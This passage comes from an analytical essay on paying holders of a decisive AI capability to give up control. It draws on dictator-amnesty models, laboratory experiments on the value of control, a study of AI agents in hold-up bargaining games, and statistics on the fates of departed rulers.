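These motives differ in how well money can satisfy them. A holder who wants more shrines can be paid, though if her values are linear she will want nearly everything. Someone who wants to be richer than a rival gains nothing from a settlement that enriches both equally. An ideologue who wants everybody to live by her rules wants control itself, so a payment would have to finance some other version of the project. Forethought describes a trade in which most of humanity turns the Milky Way into a fairly conventional utopia and a minority with more demanding aims takes all the other galaxies we can reach. This trade works because the two groups want different things. There is little to trade if both want the same resources for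 incompatible purposes and neither values additional resources less as it gets more.

Abundance also doesn't remove the fear of rivals. One commenter on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* suggests that coups lose their appeal as people come closer to satisfying their selfish wants, and points out that Norway stayed a democracy when it struck oil. Norway is a single case, as the commenter admits, and it was already a rich democracy. Another commenter replies that factions will still seize power if they believe that a rival would destroy them. If so, a frightened holder needs protection from her rivals more than she needs their money.

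The later *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* accepts that "the value placed on power over others remains problematic". It also says that the prospect of abundance changes incentives only if people understand it beforehand. That is a reason to announce something in advance, but Drexler's argument supports promising everybody a reasonable share, including those who fall behind. Such a promise makes losing less frightening without increasing the reward for winning.

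### Paying people who seize power

In 1973 kidnappers took a grandson of the oil tycoon J. Paul Getty. He refused to pay, saying that he had fourteen other grandchildren and that paying even a penny would get them all kidnapped. The kidnappers sent the boy's ear to a newspaper, and Getty paid $2.9 million. Larcom, Sarr and Willems (2013), in *What shall we do with the bad dictator?*, use the story to explain why threats to punish dictators can go wrong. A buyout is open to Getty's original objection, that paying one holder encourages the next.

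Their model has two periods. In each, a ruler chooses how many atrocities to commit, and his benefit from them depends on his malevolence, θ, which only he knows. Each atrocity takes γ in money and effort and adds φ in expected punishment (the chance of a trial multiplied by the severity of the sentence). He chooses θ/(γ + φ) atrocities per period, so he commits fewer when the expected punishment is higher.

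Other governments can't remove the dictator by force before the end of the second period, but after the first they can offer him amnesty if he leaves. Offering amnesty breaks their earlier threat, which damages their credibility, sacrifices justice and encourages future dictators. Λ is the total of these harms, and it is higher the more firmly they made the threat. They offer amnesty only when they expect the atrocities of the second period to be at least as bad as Λ.

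A ruler slightly below that level has a reason to behave worse for a while, so that governments mistake him for someone they must get rid of at any price. Larcom and colleagues call this the "Terminator effect", after the nickname of the Congolese warlord Bosco Ntaganda.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that governments judge a ruler's future conduct by his past conduct, without allowing for bluffing. (In the full model they do allow for it, and the pattern is similar.) Suppose also that a ruler who gets amnesty can negotiate extra benefits worth 0.5 to him. A firmer commitment to punish then raises γ + φ from 1 to 1.1, and Λ from 4 to 5.

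| Ruler's malevolence | First-period atrocities, weaker commitment | First-period atrocities, firmer commitment | What happens to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | Stays and risks punishment |
| 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | Exaggerates and gets amnesty |
| 6 | 6.0 | 5.5 | Gets amnesty without exaggerating |

The firmer threat restrains the mildest and the worst ruler but makes the middle one more brutal, because he now has to commit more atrocities to get amnesty. Even so, amnesty reduces the total harm he does. He commits 5 atrocities and leaves, whereas without the offer he would commit about 3.2 in each of the two periods. The case against amnesty must therefore rest mostly on how it affects other people.

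One such effect is on who tries to gain power. In the model, seeking office requires a sacrifice, and the threat of punishment makes running not worthwhile for the mildly malevolent, who have the least to gain from ruling. Benevolent candidates plan no crimes, so they run anyway. Firmer punishment therefore produces fewer malevolent rulers, but those who remain are worse on average.

Firmer punishment can raise or lower the average malevolence of rulers. Suppose that malevolence is spread evenly from 0 to 10 among potential malevolent candidates, and that there are half as many benevolent candidates. If the threat of punishment deters everyone below 2, there is a 62% chance of a malevolent ruler, and malevolent rulers average 6. If it deters everyone below 4, the chance falls to 55% but the average rises to 7. Counting benevolent rulers as 0, the overall average rises slightly, from 3.7 to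 3.8. With nine-tenths as many benevolent candidates, it would fall slightly. Larcom and colleagues do not conclude whether firmer punishment generally does more good than harm.

The real cases that Larcom and colleagues cite are suggestive at best. After the International Criminal Court indicted the Ugandan rebel leader Joseph Kony in 2005, he rebuilt his forces, refused to sign a peace treaty in 2008 unless the court dropped the charges, and then launched an offensive that killed at least 800 people in about three weeks. Ntaganda's men attacked the city of Goma after news that Congo would enforce his indictment, and a spokesman said all they wanted was negotiations. But Ntaganda got no amnesty and gave himself up in 2013. Both cases fit the Terminator effect, though commanders also attack for many other reasons. Larcom and colleagues say it is too early to judge whether the court deters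 people from seeking power.

The model applies to AI only while others can still stop the holder. Once her advantage is decisive, she has no trial to fear, φ is close to zero, and amnesty is worth almost nothing to her. Before that point, announcing that the world will pay holders attracts people who would otherwise think the attempt too dangerous, which is roughly the opposite of what a firmer threat does. In Forethought's example, a reliable promise of 5,000 units to anyone who reaches an even chance of winning would make reaching that point fifty times as valuable. Many of the newcomers would want the money more than the power, so the typical holder might be easier to buy out, but there would be more holders to pay and more chances for something to go wrong.

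Publicity has risks of its own. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warns that talk of small groups taking over could give ambitious people ideas, or lead others to grab power first because they expect somebody else to. It also suggests that anyone willing to seize power is quite likely to have other bad traits, and that spite or fanaticism could persist even in a perfectly secure ruler. A public price list would do little to dissuade such a person, but she would learn from it that governments expect to have to negotiate.

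Announcing that nobody will ever be paid is not clearly better. The refusal deters if it is believable. But a holder who can threaten enough harm will expect governments to give in, as Getty did, and a firmer refusal only gives her a reason to look more dangerous. She might stage a cyberattack, or exaggerate her system's abilities to a buyer that has no good way to check them.

Larcom and colleagues suggest bringing in tougher punishment gradually, since it comes too late to deter current dictators from taking power. They think it might have been better to give the court authority only over rulers who took office after its creation. For AI, this favours settling the rules before anyone is close to a decisive capability, with separate terms for the companies and governments already pursuing one.

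The buyer could also fix the payment in advance, so that it doesn't rise with the threat, and offer it to every serious developer that accepts limits on its control, whether or not it is ahead. That would remove much of the reward for racing or for looking dangerous. Holders who had used their systems to attack people would forfeit the money and face prosecution. But this rule would leave the most dangerous holders with nothing to gain by stepping down, and governments would be most tempted to break the rule for them.

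## Laboratory experiments on control and commitment

In the formula for the holder's price, K is the taste for being in charge. Economists have tried to measure something like it by giving people the right to make a decision and seeing how much money they will give up to keep it. Other experiments test the commitment problem by letting people make bargains with different levels of enforcement. The subjects are mostly students, who typically earn between $5 and $35.

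### Putting a price on control

Someone may refuse to hand over a decision because she thinks she will do better herself, or because she is avoiding a risk. An experiment has to rule out both explanations to show that she values control. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) used a quiz to do this in *The Control Premium*.

In an earlier working paper, Owens and colleagues (2012) describe a design in which students at the University of Delaware each faced ten logic questions and an anonymous partner faced ten others. Before answering, each student saw every question on both quizzes for 15 seconds. She then stated the percentage chance that she would get each of her own questions right, and that her partner would get each of his right.

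Under the payment rule, a participant did best by reporting her true estimate. The computer drew a percentage at random. If her estimate was above the draw, she won $20 if the question was later answered correctly. Otherwise she got a lottery that paid $20 with the drawn probability. Suppose she believed the chance of a correct answer was 60% but said 70%. If the computer drew 65%, her payment would depend on the quiz, which by her own estimate gave her a 60% chance of winning, instead of on a lottery with a 65% chance. Understating the chance could also make her less likely to win.

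She learned about the next task only then. Ten times, she chose between a bet that paid $20 if she answered a particular question correctly and a bet that paid $20 if her partner answered a different one correctly. The screen showed her own two estimates but not the questions. Since both bets paid $20 or nothing, even a very cautious person should have taken the one she thought more likely to pay. Attitudes to risk therefore can't explain choosing the other bet, and neither can overconfidence, which is already in her estimates. If she gave herself a 55% chance and her partner 65%, betting on herself lowered her expected earnings by $2, so choosing that bet showed that relying on herself was worth at least $2 to her.

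If the students had cared only about money, their own estimates imply that they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of choices. They did so in 64.9%. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to bet on themselves, or $0.62 to $1.19 according to the working paper. This premium varied a lot between students. The most common value was zero, a little over a quarter of the students had a positive premium, and some would have paid to let their partner's answer decide.

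A student also knows less about her partner than about herself, and many people dislike unknown odds. But the premium hardly changed when Owens and colleagues told some students how confident the partner was, how he had scored on an earlier quiz and how many previous participants had solved the question.

Many people value control for its own sake, at least to a small degree. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) found that a large majority of subjects valued decision rights beyond what those rights could earn them.

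### Refusing a profitable handover

*The Control Premium* is about who answers a quiz question. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) reports an experiment that is closer to a buyout, because in each round one person starts with authority over another and can irrevocably give it away. The experiment involved 504 people, mostly students in Zurich, who earned an average of about $35 in the main sessions.

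A principal and an agent had to pick one of 36 cards. One card, face up, paid each of them 10 points. Among the 35 face-down cards, one was the principal's favourite, one was the agent's favourite, and the other 33 paid nothing. Each player could pay for a chance to see all the cards, and a higher chance cost more. The principal began with authority over the choice and decided, before anyone searched, whether to transfer it to the agent. The player without authority could only recommend a card.

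Each player's favourite was worth 40 points to them. When the agent's favourite was worth only 20 to the principal, she did best to keep control, and principals handed it over in about 15% of rounds. When it was worth 35, she did better to hand over control. She lost little if the agent got his way, and having authority gave him more reason to search, which spared her the cost of searching. If everyone had maximised expected earnings, principals would always have transferred control in those rounds, but they did so in 35.5% or 42.7% of them, depending on what the agent stood to gain.

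The 42.7% comes from a version in which handing over control should have made both players richer, as a buyout is meant to. Principals who gave up control in this version earned 44.5% more than those who kept it. That comparison may overstate the benefit of handing over, since the people who chose to do so may have been better players. But Fehr and colleagues also asked principals what they expected the agent to do. Judged by those expectations, 92% of the decisions to keep control in this version were mistakes if the principal would have searched sensibly after a handover, and 75% were mistakes even if she would have done nothing. Practice helped only somewhat. In a 50-round version with a larger gain from handing over, principals still kept control in more than two-fifths of the last 25 rounds.

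People seem to keep control partly because they hate being overruled. Sometimes a principal gave up authority and found her favourite card, but the agent chose his own instead. She was then less likely to give up authority in the next round than a principal who had found nothing, although both principals earned the same from the agent's card. Principals also gave up authority more often in a version where they could not be overruled, even though doing so was less profitable. Fehr and colleagues think regret may explain this, because a principal who has found her card knows exactly what she would have got by keeping control.

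For a buyout, this counts against keeping the former holder on as an adviser, because she would know the system better than anyone but see others ignore her advice. Between 30% and 50% of players without authority made no effort to search, although a little effort would almost always have been worthwhile. This could be a problem for a public body that needs the seller's engineers to explain how her system works, since they might make similarly little effort.

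### Deciding for oneself and deciding for others

A person may hold on to authority because she wants to run her own life or because she likes running other people's. Money and safety largely satisfy the first wish but do nothing for the second, since the buyer wants her to give up power over others.

To isolate the desire to control another person's pay, Pikulina and Tergiman, in *Preferences for Power* (2020), had 288 students at Pennsylvania State University play a game in which the decider's own pay was certain. She could accept $12.30 each for herself and a stranger, or pay up to $2 to set the stranger's pay anywhere from $0 to $16.30.

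A student might pay because she wanted the stranger to have more, so the second part of the game offered the same outcomes as fixed packages. For example, a student who had paid $1 and given the stranger $14 now chose between $11.30 for herself with $14 for the stranger, and $12.30 for each. If she had paid because she wanted the first outcome, she should have picked it again, so switching to the equal split meant that she had paid for the act of choosing.

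Of the 178 students whose choices were consistent enough to classify, 27.5% paid for the power to choose but never for the outcome, and were willing to pay $1.08 on average. Another 4.5% liked both the power and the outcome, and 47.8% paid for neither.

The 27.5% had no consistent goal for the stranger's pay. They gave $9.91 on average, less than the stranger would have received if they had not intervened. In two rounds where their own pay was the same, only 40.8% of them gave the same amount both times, compared with 97.1% of the students who cared about the stranger's pay. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that people who want power mostly want it for a particular project, which could perhaps be funded in exchange for their giving up control.

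Almost nobody paid for power alone in a version of the game where a charity took the stranger's place. The demand also vanished when paying meant that a computer would set the stranger's pay at random. The charity result suggests that a large foundation, the usual consolation for a departing magnate, may be a poor substitute for authority over people.

That last variation may help explain why other researchers found little desire for power. Neri and Rommeswinkel, in *Decision Rights*, conclude that most of their participants valued decision rights because they disliked interference, which explained behaviour better than freedom of choice or power over others did. Ferreira, in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, reports that participants in both France and Japan valued control, but that self-reliance was the only significant motive. Pikulina and Tergiman point out that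 in earlier work by both groups, people could buy only a chance of affecting another person's pay. The holder of a decisive capability could determine other people's lives directly, which is closer to the version of the experiment in which participants showed a demand for power.

Still, the disagreement is real and extends to interference. Pikulina and Tergiman (2020), in *The Role of Non-Interference in Preferences for Autonomy in Pay*, found that most subjects would pay nothing to reduce interference when doing so had no practical benefit, but the minority who would pay gave up a meaningful part of their earnings. The safest reading is that all these motives exist, in shares that depend heavily on the game.

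Power may consist of several things. *Allures of Power Data* (Gidseg, 2026) separates a person's awareness of her own power, other people's awareness of it, and her ability to choose what happens to them. A buyer could still provide some of the second through titles and ceremonies, much as constitutional monarchies do.

### Bargains with and without enforcement

*The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) tests in the laboratory whether bargains fail because players cannot make binding promises, as in Acemoglu's model. The experiment varied how far players could commit themselves. In some treatments, players differed in their ability to commit. In others, they could commit only after political power changed hands.

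More commitment led to better outcomes for the group, including in the unequal treatments and in those that required a transfer of power. This is encouraging for buyouts, which require such a transfer and in which perhaps only one side can make a believable promise.

However, the players cooperated more than the theory predicted when little commitment was available, and less than it predicted when a lot was available. Only large improvements in commitment had a significant effect on the total gain. A buyer that makes its promise of immunity slightly harder to repeal may therefore gain nothing from the change.

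The same pattern appears in experiments on *hold-up*, where one party has to make a costly move before the other pays. For example, suppose a supplier can spend $8,000 adapting a machine that only one customer wants, raising its value to him from $10,000 to $22,000. Once she has spent the money, he can offer her $1,000, and she will take it because the alternative is nothing. If she expects this, she won't adapt the machine.

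An option contract can solve the problem. The customer may buy at $15,000, and if he doesn't, there is no sale. He will use the option only if the machine has been adapted, so adapting it earns the seller $7,000. But if he can let the option lapse and then make a lower offer, the contract no longer protects her, at least in theory.

In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, play this game. They compared the results with those of a 2011 experiment in which Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz had people play it with the same numbers, in euros. The table gives the share of pairs in which the supplier invested.

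| Contract | Theory | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the customer names a price afterwards | 0% | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price, with the sale automatic | 0% | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option that the customer can renegotiate | 0% | 67.2% | 0% |
| Option that nobody can renegotiate | 100% | 90.9% | 100% |

People trusted each other far more than is optimal in theory when they had no protection, and slightly less when they had complete protection. Hoppe and Schmitz attribute the effect of the renegotiable option to its role as a reference point for what each side feels entitled to. The AI agents showed no such effect. When Yao and colleagues mentioned $15,000 as the usual price, without binding anyone to it, no supplier adapted the machine either. When they asked the AI customers what they would offer for a machine that had already been adapted, none offered more than $1,000.

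Yao and colleagues removed the agents' instruction to maximise profit, which might have explained their ruthlessness, and every investment decision stayed the same under the three contracts they retested. The agents were also not simply reciting the textbook answer that options encourage investment. With new numbers, the customer would buy even an unadapted machine, so adapting it only added cost, and no supplier did it.

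A holder who hands over her system before she is paid is in the supplier's position, and a legislature's right to revise the deal corresponds to the customer's right to reopen the price. Among people, a renegotiable contract gave suppliers some protection because many expected their customers to respect it. If the buyer left the payments to AI agents that behaved like the models tested, that protection would disappear, and a holder advised by a similar agent would refuse to sell. However, these were one-off games between two models, and Yao and colleagues expect that renegotiable contracts might regain a role where the parties deal with each other repeatedly.

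The rules of the game prevented players from renegotiating the contract that always worked. Galiani and colleagues likewise gave their players the power to commit. The experiments show what enforcement achieves, but not how to create it.

### From students to people who sought power

The laboratory figures give implausible prices for a holder who could rule a country. A student who gives up $1.08 out of $12.30 for power has a K of about 0.09, if we treat the $12.30 as everything she owns. A holder with the same K would sell for about 10% more than she already has. If we also count $10,000 in savings, the student's K falls to about 0.0001 and the premium to 0.01%. The students were buying a tiny amount of power, control over one stranger's pay for a few minutes, and the experiments didn't measure how the price rises with the amount. Even at this scale, about one in seven of the students who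 paid only for power would pay $2, the highest price Pikulina and Tergiman asked, so the most they would pay is unknown.

Holders are also an unusual group. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people who enjoy power for its own sake are ten times as likely as others to acquire a decisive capability. If 27.5% of the population enjoy power in this way, they would make up about 79% of holders. Those holders would probably also enjoy power more than the average student does, and they would have spent years gaining it, whereas the principals in Zurich received their authority at random.

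A holder who sells could also lose her freedom or her life, whereas a principal who gave up control in Zurich could lose only a few points. Some of the holder's reluctance would then be ordinary fear, which good guarantees might reduce. The temptation to break a promise grows with the stakes, so the unexpected cooperation among weakly committed players is a poor guide to what a government would do with billions of dollars at issue.

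The experiments are better evidence about which motives exist than about how strong those motives would be in holders of a decisive AI capability. They make it hard to defend a model in which holders care only about money, since people in several countries gave up earnings for control even after researchers accounted for the obvious financial reasons to do so. But many participants would give up no earnings for control. Such a person might come to hold a decisive capability because her company happened to build it, and she might sell for little more than safety and a comfortable fortune. The buyer could not identify her by asking, because she would get a better price by pretending to love power.

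## Statistics on what happens to rulers who leave

Enough rulers have left office for political scientists to compile statistics on what happened to them. These statistics are relevant to how far a ruler can trust an exit guarantee and how much power he must keep to trust it.

### Constitutions that outlived dictators

*Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2014) traced the last ruler before each of 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004. Within a year of leaving office, 19 had gone into exile, gone to prison or died violently. In 54 cases the new democracy kept a constitution written under dictatorship, and in the other 59 it wrote a new one or returned to an older democratic one. Rulers did much better where the dictatorship's constitution survived.

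| Constitution under the new democracy | Rulers | Punished within a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written under dictatorship | 54 | 5 | 9% |
| New, or from an earlier democracy | 59 | 14 | 24% |
| All | 113 | 19 | 17% |

Albertus and Menaldo report the two rates as 4% and 12% because they divide each number by all 113 transitions. But a ruler deciding whether to leave wants to know his risk under the constitution he will live under, which means dividing by the number of transitions with each type of constitution (54 and 59).

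"Dictator" is a loose word for some of these people. It covers anyone who governed before their country met the study's definition of democracy, so the list includes William Gladstone, who left office as Britain's prime minister in 1885. It also includes Michael Collins, who led Ireland for eleven days in 1922. The study counts his killing in the civil war as a punishment. Another 29 were caretakers who held power for less than a year to organise elections and had little to fear.

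The numbers are also small. In a simple comparison of proportions, the gap between 9% and 24% is only just statistically significant at the 5% level, and it would not be if the new democracies had punished one more ruler in the first row. The result looks firmer when Albertus and Menaldo control for each country's circumstances and the ruler's record in wars and international crises. In their regressions, the estimated reduction in risk rises from 15 percentage points without these controls, the same as the gap in the table, to 19 points with them. The result also holds when they drop the caretakers, and when they add everyone who held power during the last year before the transition.

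### Strong constitutions or strong rulers

A ruler strong enough to impose a constitution on his successors may be strong enough to stay out of prison without one. To separate the constitution's effect from that of the ruler's strength, Albertus and Menaldo use *instrumental variables*, which are factors that should affect the ruler's fate only by affecting whether the constitution survives. They use the age of the state and whether the dictatorship had an effective legislature. They chose age because they reason that old states have the administrative capacity to keep a constitution in force.

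Neither factor predicts the survival of constitutions very well. In the main version their t-values are 1.82 and 1.63, below the usual minimum of about 2 for a single variable. Albertus and Menaldo report an F-statistic of 16.77, above the usual threshold of 10 for a strong instrument, but this probably describes the whole equation, including the control variables. Unless the two factors are closely correlated, their t-values imply a joint F of only about 3.

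The resulting estimates are implausibly large. Read in the ordinary way, they mean that an inherited constitution lowers the chance of punishment by between 91 and 144 percentage points, which is impossible when the risk is 24%. A footnote warns against reading them as probabilities, which leaves little to learn from them except the direction of the effect. The instruments may also affect punishment in ways other than through the constitution. For example, a parliament with long practice in checking the executive might refuse to persecute a former ruler whatever the constitution said. Albertus and Menaldo reply that some powerful rulers without an inherited constitution were punished, such as Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, while weak ones with one, such as Indonesia's B. J. Habibie, were not. These cases show that strength alone doesn't determine whether a ruler is punished, but they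 don't justify the paper's confident claim to have found a causal relationship.

The data are also limited as a guide to buyouts because all 113 rulers left power, and better instruments would not fix this. A ruler who expected his successors to break their word had good reason to stay, and if he stayed long enough he never entered the data. So 17% probably understates the risk facing the rulers who are hardest to persuade. Some of the 113 also made no deal but fell to coups or uprisings, and their fates are weak evidence about whether successors keep promises.

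The study also counts only punishments within a year of a ruler leaving office. Albertus and Menaldo follow earlier researchers in this, because a later punishment may be a response to something the ruler did after leaving. As a result, Augusto Pinochet of Chile and Chun Doo-hwan of South Korea both count as safe departures under inherited constitutions, even though British police arrested Pinochet and a Korean court sentenced Chun to death (he later received a pardon) eight years after each stepped down. A separate calculation found that, among rulers who had died by the end of the data, those who left an inherited constitution behind them lived significantly longer after losing power, but this doesn't show that they avoided prosecution.

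### What the safe rulers kept

Albertus and Menaldo examine how rules that a dictator wrote for his own benefit affect later politics, to explain why a new democracy would respect them. Using data on democracies since the Second World War, they find that a constitution inherited from a dictatorship raises the chance of proportional representation by 22 percentage points and the chance of a right-wing government by 15. Democracies with such constitutions also have armed forces a third larger, and their voters are 34 percentage points less likely to elect both their local executive and their local council directly.

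Each of these gives the old elite a way to defend itself. Proportional representation helps small conservative parties win enough seats to obstruct a prosecution. When Bulgarian prosecutors charged the former communist leader Andrei Lukanov with corruption, his party, which held 44% of the seats in parliament, got the charges dropped. A large army can threaten to intervene. That threat fades as officers retire and democracy becomes normal, so departing rulers try to use it to secure formal rules while they still have it.

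The rules then tend to last. Changing a constitution takes a broad coalition, which is hard to assemble. An open breach also gives the army and the old elite a clear signal to act together. A government that ignores the immunity clause risks its opponents ignoring other clauses. The old elite can also use its position to gain more power, by redrawing electoral districts or funding parties and newspapers.

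Such protections address the citizens' half of the double commitment problem by leaving the ruler, or people like him, with power. The guarantees that worked in this study were vetoes, seats and soldiers, so a ruler protected by them has not given up all his power. In the worst case, the people who paid him to leave have replaced a dictatorship with a democracy in which his allies can block any law they dislike.

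The buyer will still be tempted to let a ruler keep some power, because that costs less than paying him. For example, a ruler might be willing to retire for a guaranteed 1,000 units, but be left with 1 unit if he is punished. By the logarithmic formula used earlier for the holder's price, he would need a promise of about 2,000 units if the risk of punishment is 9%, and between 8,000 and 9,000 if it is 24%. A buyer that can't raise the larger sum can offer him a veto instead.

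In an ordinary country that may be a good bargain, because a former elite with a blocking minority can do little with it except block. A harmless share of a decisive AI capability is harder to imagine. If the company head keeps a veto over how the public body uses the system, she can protect herself, but she can also stop the public body from defending anyone else against the next company. A right to shut the system down is worse, because whoever has it can demand almost anything in return for not using it. South Africa's transitional constitution gave the outgoing party a place in government only until 1999, and a seller's veto could also expire, or apply only to decisions about her own money and liberty. But a narrower veto depends more on other people to respect it.

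### Secrets and elections

Some rulers left power safely with much less. In 1989 several communist governments in Eastern Europe offered their opponents free elections in return for a promise of amnesty. Nobody could enforce the promise, yet in many of these countries the opposition won power and kept its word. *Captured Commitments* (Nalepa 2010) explains this with case studies of Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Nalepa argues that the opposition had "skeletons in its closet", such as members who had informed for the secret police, and that the departing communists knew how many there were when the opposition itself did not.

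An example with invented numbers shows how the ignorance helps. Suppose the new government would gain 1 from punishing the old leaders, but would lose 4 if the files were opened and turned out to be full of its own people. It will then keep its promise whenever it puts the chance of that at 25% or more. Suppose it starts at 20%. The communists' willingness to leave is evidence that the files are damaging, because leaders with damaging files have less to fear. If all the leaders with such files step down, and half of those without them bluff by doing the same while the rest are too frightened to, the chance after a departure rises to a third, and the government leaves everyone alone. But if every leader without such files also steps down, a departure is not evidence either way, the chance stays at 20%, and the government starts prosecuting.

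This kind of insurance leaves the buyer with far more power than a veto would. The communists could embarrass the new governments, but they could not use the files to pass a budget or command an army. The insurance also weakens over time, because politicians who took no part in the original bargain, or were too young to have informed on anybody, can open the archives at no risk to themselves. As early as 1991, Czechoslovakia passed a law barring former secret-police collaborators from many public posts.

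A company head might have a similar guarantee. If officials had used her company's AI for years to draft plans and settle doubts, its records could embarrass much of the government buying her out. She could leave with no say over the technology and still expect ministers to hesitate to prosecute her. This guarantee is ugly and close to blackmail, and an official with a clean record would have an incentive to call for her trial.

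Elections may protect a ruler too. In *Retirement Planning for Dictators*, Tanaka (2016) studies autocrats between 1960 and 2004, when autocratic regimes held 136 elections in which the opposition could legally compete. He compares rulers who held such elections with rulers who didn't, weighting the cases so that the two groups have similar recorded characteristics. The rulers who held elections were more likely to avoid exile, prosecution, execution and removal by foreign forces. Tanaka suggests two reasons. Some rulers held the election in exchange for an explicit promise of protection, as Jerry Rawlings did in Ghana, where the new constitution gave members of his regime immunity at home. Others gained enough legitimacy that punishing them would have looked bad and discouraged the next dictator from holding an election.

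A confident ruler is more willing to risk an election and more likely to retire in peace, and weighting can't adjust for confidence because nobody recorded it. But if Tanaka is right about the second reason, part of a ruler's safety comes from other countries' interest in the next transition. A buyer dealing with several AI companies would have a similar interest in the next deal, at least until it had bought out the last of them.

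### Exile before and after 1998

A ruler who flees abroad doesn't need seats or secrets to protect him, because his enemies can't reach him. *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?* (Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch, 2017) finds that 52 countries have taken in at least one dictator since 1946. The United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, Argentina and France have each taken in five or more. Fugitive rulers mostly avoid democracies other than powerful allies, because voters may object to hosting them and courts may act against them.

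Krcmaric (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, finds that rulers who presided over mass atrocities used to go into exile at almost the same rate as other rulers, but are now about six times less likely to do so. He dates the change to 1998, when governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court and the British police arrested Pinochet, the first former leader to be arrested by a foreign state for international crimes.

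*The Price of Justice* (Krcmaric 2014), an early draft, estimates how a ruler's culpability affects his chance of going into exile. It counts a ruler as culpable once his government begins a campaign that kills at least 1,000 civilians. Each observation is one ruler in one year, with 5,257 observations for 1960–1997 and 2,224 for 1998–2010. In the earlier period, culpability makes no detectable difference to the chance of exile. In the later period, it cuts the odds to about an eighth, which the draft reports as a sevenfold difference in probability.

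However, exile is rare even for innocent rulers in serious trouble, whose chance of it is only a few per cent a year, so the later estimate rests on a handful of departures. Its standard error implies that the true reduction in the odds could be anything from 1.5-fold to more than 40-fold. Two checks make the general finding more believable. Krcmaric ran a statistical search for the sharpest break in culpable rulers' rate of exile, without specifying a date in advance, and found it in 1997. Culpability made no difference between 1989 and 1997 either, which is evidence against the end of the Cold War as the explanation, though there were few exiles in those nine years.

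Rulers who can't leave may fight on. After 1998, civil conflicts under culpable rulers ended at roughly half the rate of other conflicts, according to the draft. This result is shakier than the one on exile, because such conflicts already ended at about four-fifths the rate of others before 1998, and the change from four-fifths to a half is small enough to be chance. The courts may also have deterred atrocities. Krcmaric's dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), reports that leaders have been about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities since 1998, and he thinks they want to keep exile open as an option. Much else changed in the same years, so it is hard to know how much of the decline is due to the courts.

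It is fairly clear that a buyout is easier to arrange before a company head has used her system to harm anyone, while she can still retire almost anywhere. Once she has used it to kill people, fewer countries will accept her and fewer governments can promise to leave her alone, so she will want more for stepping down or will refuse.

Exile has another, possibly fatal, weakness as a guarantee for the seller. Idi Amin lived safely in Saudi Arabia because the people who had driven him out of Uganda had no power there. But the buyer of a decisive AI capability would have power over whichever country took the seller in, and the system she had sold would be harder to hide from than a court in The Hague. Exile would protect her only if her host, or somebody friendly to her host, shared control of that system.

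### Amnesties that other people can cancel

Rebel leaders react to the same courts in nearly the opposite way. Kim's *The Narrowing Path* tracked 439 rebel leaders between 1989 and 2017 and found that 101 of them (23%) went into exile at least once. Leaders implicated in serious abuses were more likely to flee when their home government had bound itself to punish such crimes or when the International Criminal Court intervened. They also chose countries where they were less likely to be brought to justice.

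Fear of trial keeps strong leaders in place and drives weak ones away, because they face different risks if they stay. A head of state with an army is safest at home for as long as he rules. A rebel is usually much weaker than the government he is fighting, and has to leave if it can't offer him a believable amnesty. A company head whom regulators could still shut down is in something like the rebel's position, so a threat of prosecution might persuade them to give up control. A company head with a decisive advantage is in something like the ruler's position, and the same threat would only make them hold on.

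Rebel leaders sometimes keep their power after fleeing. Gulbuddin Hekmatyar of Afghanistan and the Chadian leader Erdimi ran their movements from abroad during exiles of 22 and 17 years. A former holder of decisive AI capabilities may also keep power in exile if the buyer doesn't verify what she took with her.

Kim's cases also show that courts can block an amnesty even when the government that gave it wants to keep it. Nepal's Supreme Court refused an amnesty for Maoist rebels in 2015, and courts in Argentina and Sierra Leone struck down amnesties already granted. López and Dancy (2026), in *The Paradox of Punishing for a Democratic Future*, add Uruguay, where voters had approved an amnesty law in a referendum but the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in 2011 that the law had no legal effect. South Africa's Constitutional Court, however, upheld the country's amnesty, reasoning that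 the move to democracy had required it. Most of these disputes concerned grave crimes such as murder and torture. A promise not to prosecute the company head for breaking competition law would probably survive in court, but one that covered killings might not, even if the buyer meant to keep it.

López and Dancy studied human rights trials of state officials worldwide from 1970 to 2020 and found that, on average, the trials neither strengthened nor weakened institutions such as free elections and independent courts. Trials were associated with more civic activism and more political polarisation. These are only associations, and divided countries may simply hold more trials. Supporters of amnesties often say that trying former rulers endangers a young democracy, which would give a new government a selfish reason to keep a promise of amnesty. The findings give a former ruler little reason to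 rely on this, since a government that wants to prosecute him can't expect its institutions to suffer much.

### Rulers with nobody behind them

*Personalist* rulers govern through relatives, clients and appointees who depend on them alone. Albertus and Menaldo find that democracies punish these rulers more often than military rulers, and probably more often than the leaders of single-party regimes. A dictator who came up through a strong party can lose an election and still have the party in parliament, and a general has fellow officers who keep their weapons. Personalist rulers usually have neither, and the people who might have protected them lose power along with them.

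They also seem to know it. Escribà-Folch and Wright's *Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival* (2015) examines how dictatorships respond when neighbouring countries try officials for human rights abuses. Personalist regimes became less likely to democratize, but the trials did not deter other dictatorships from democratizing. Their earlier summary of the work, *Do Human Rights Prosecutions Deter Dictators From Leaving Power?* (2011), reports no link between such trials and the chance that one dictatorship gives way to another. That fits their explanation, because courts prosecute former rulers mostly after a move to democracy.

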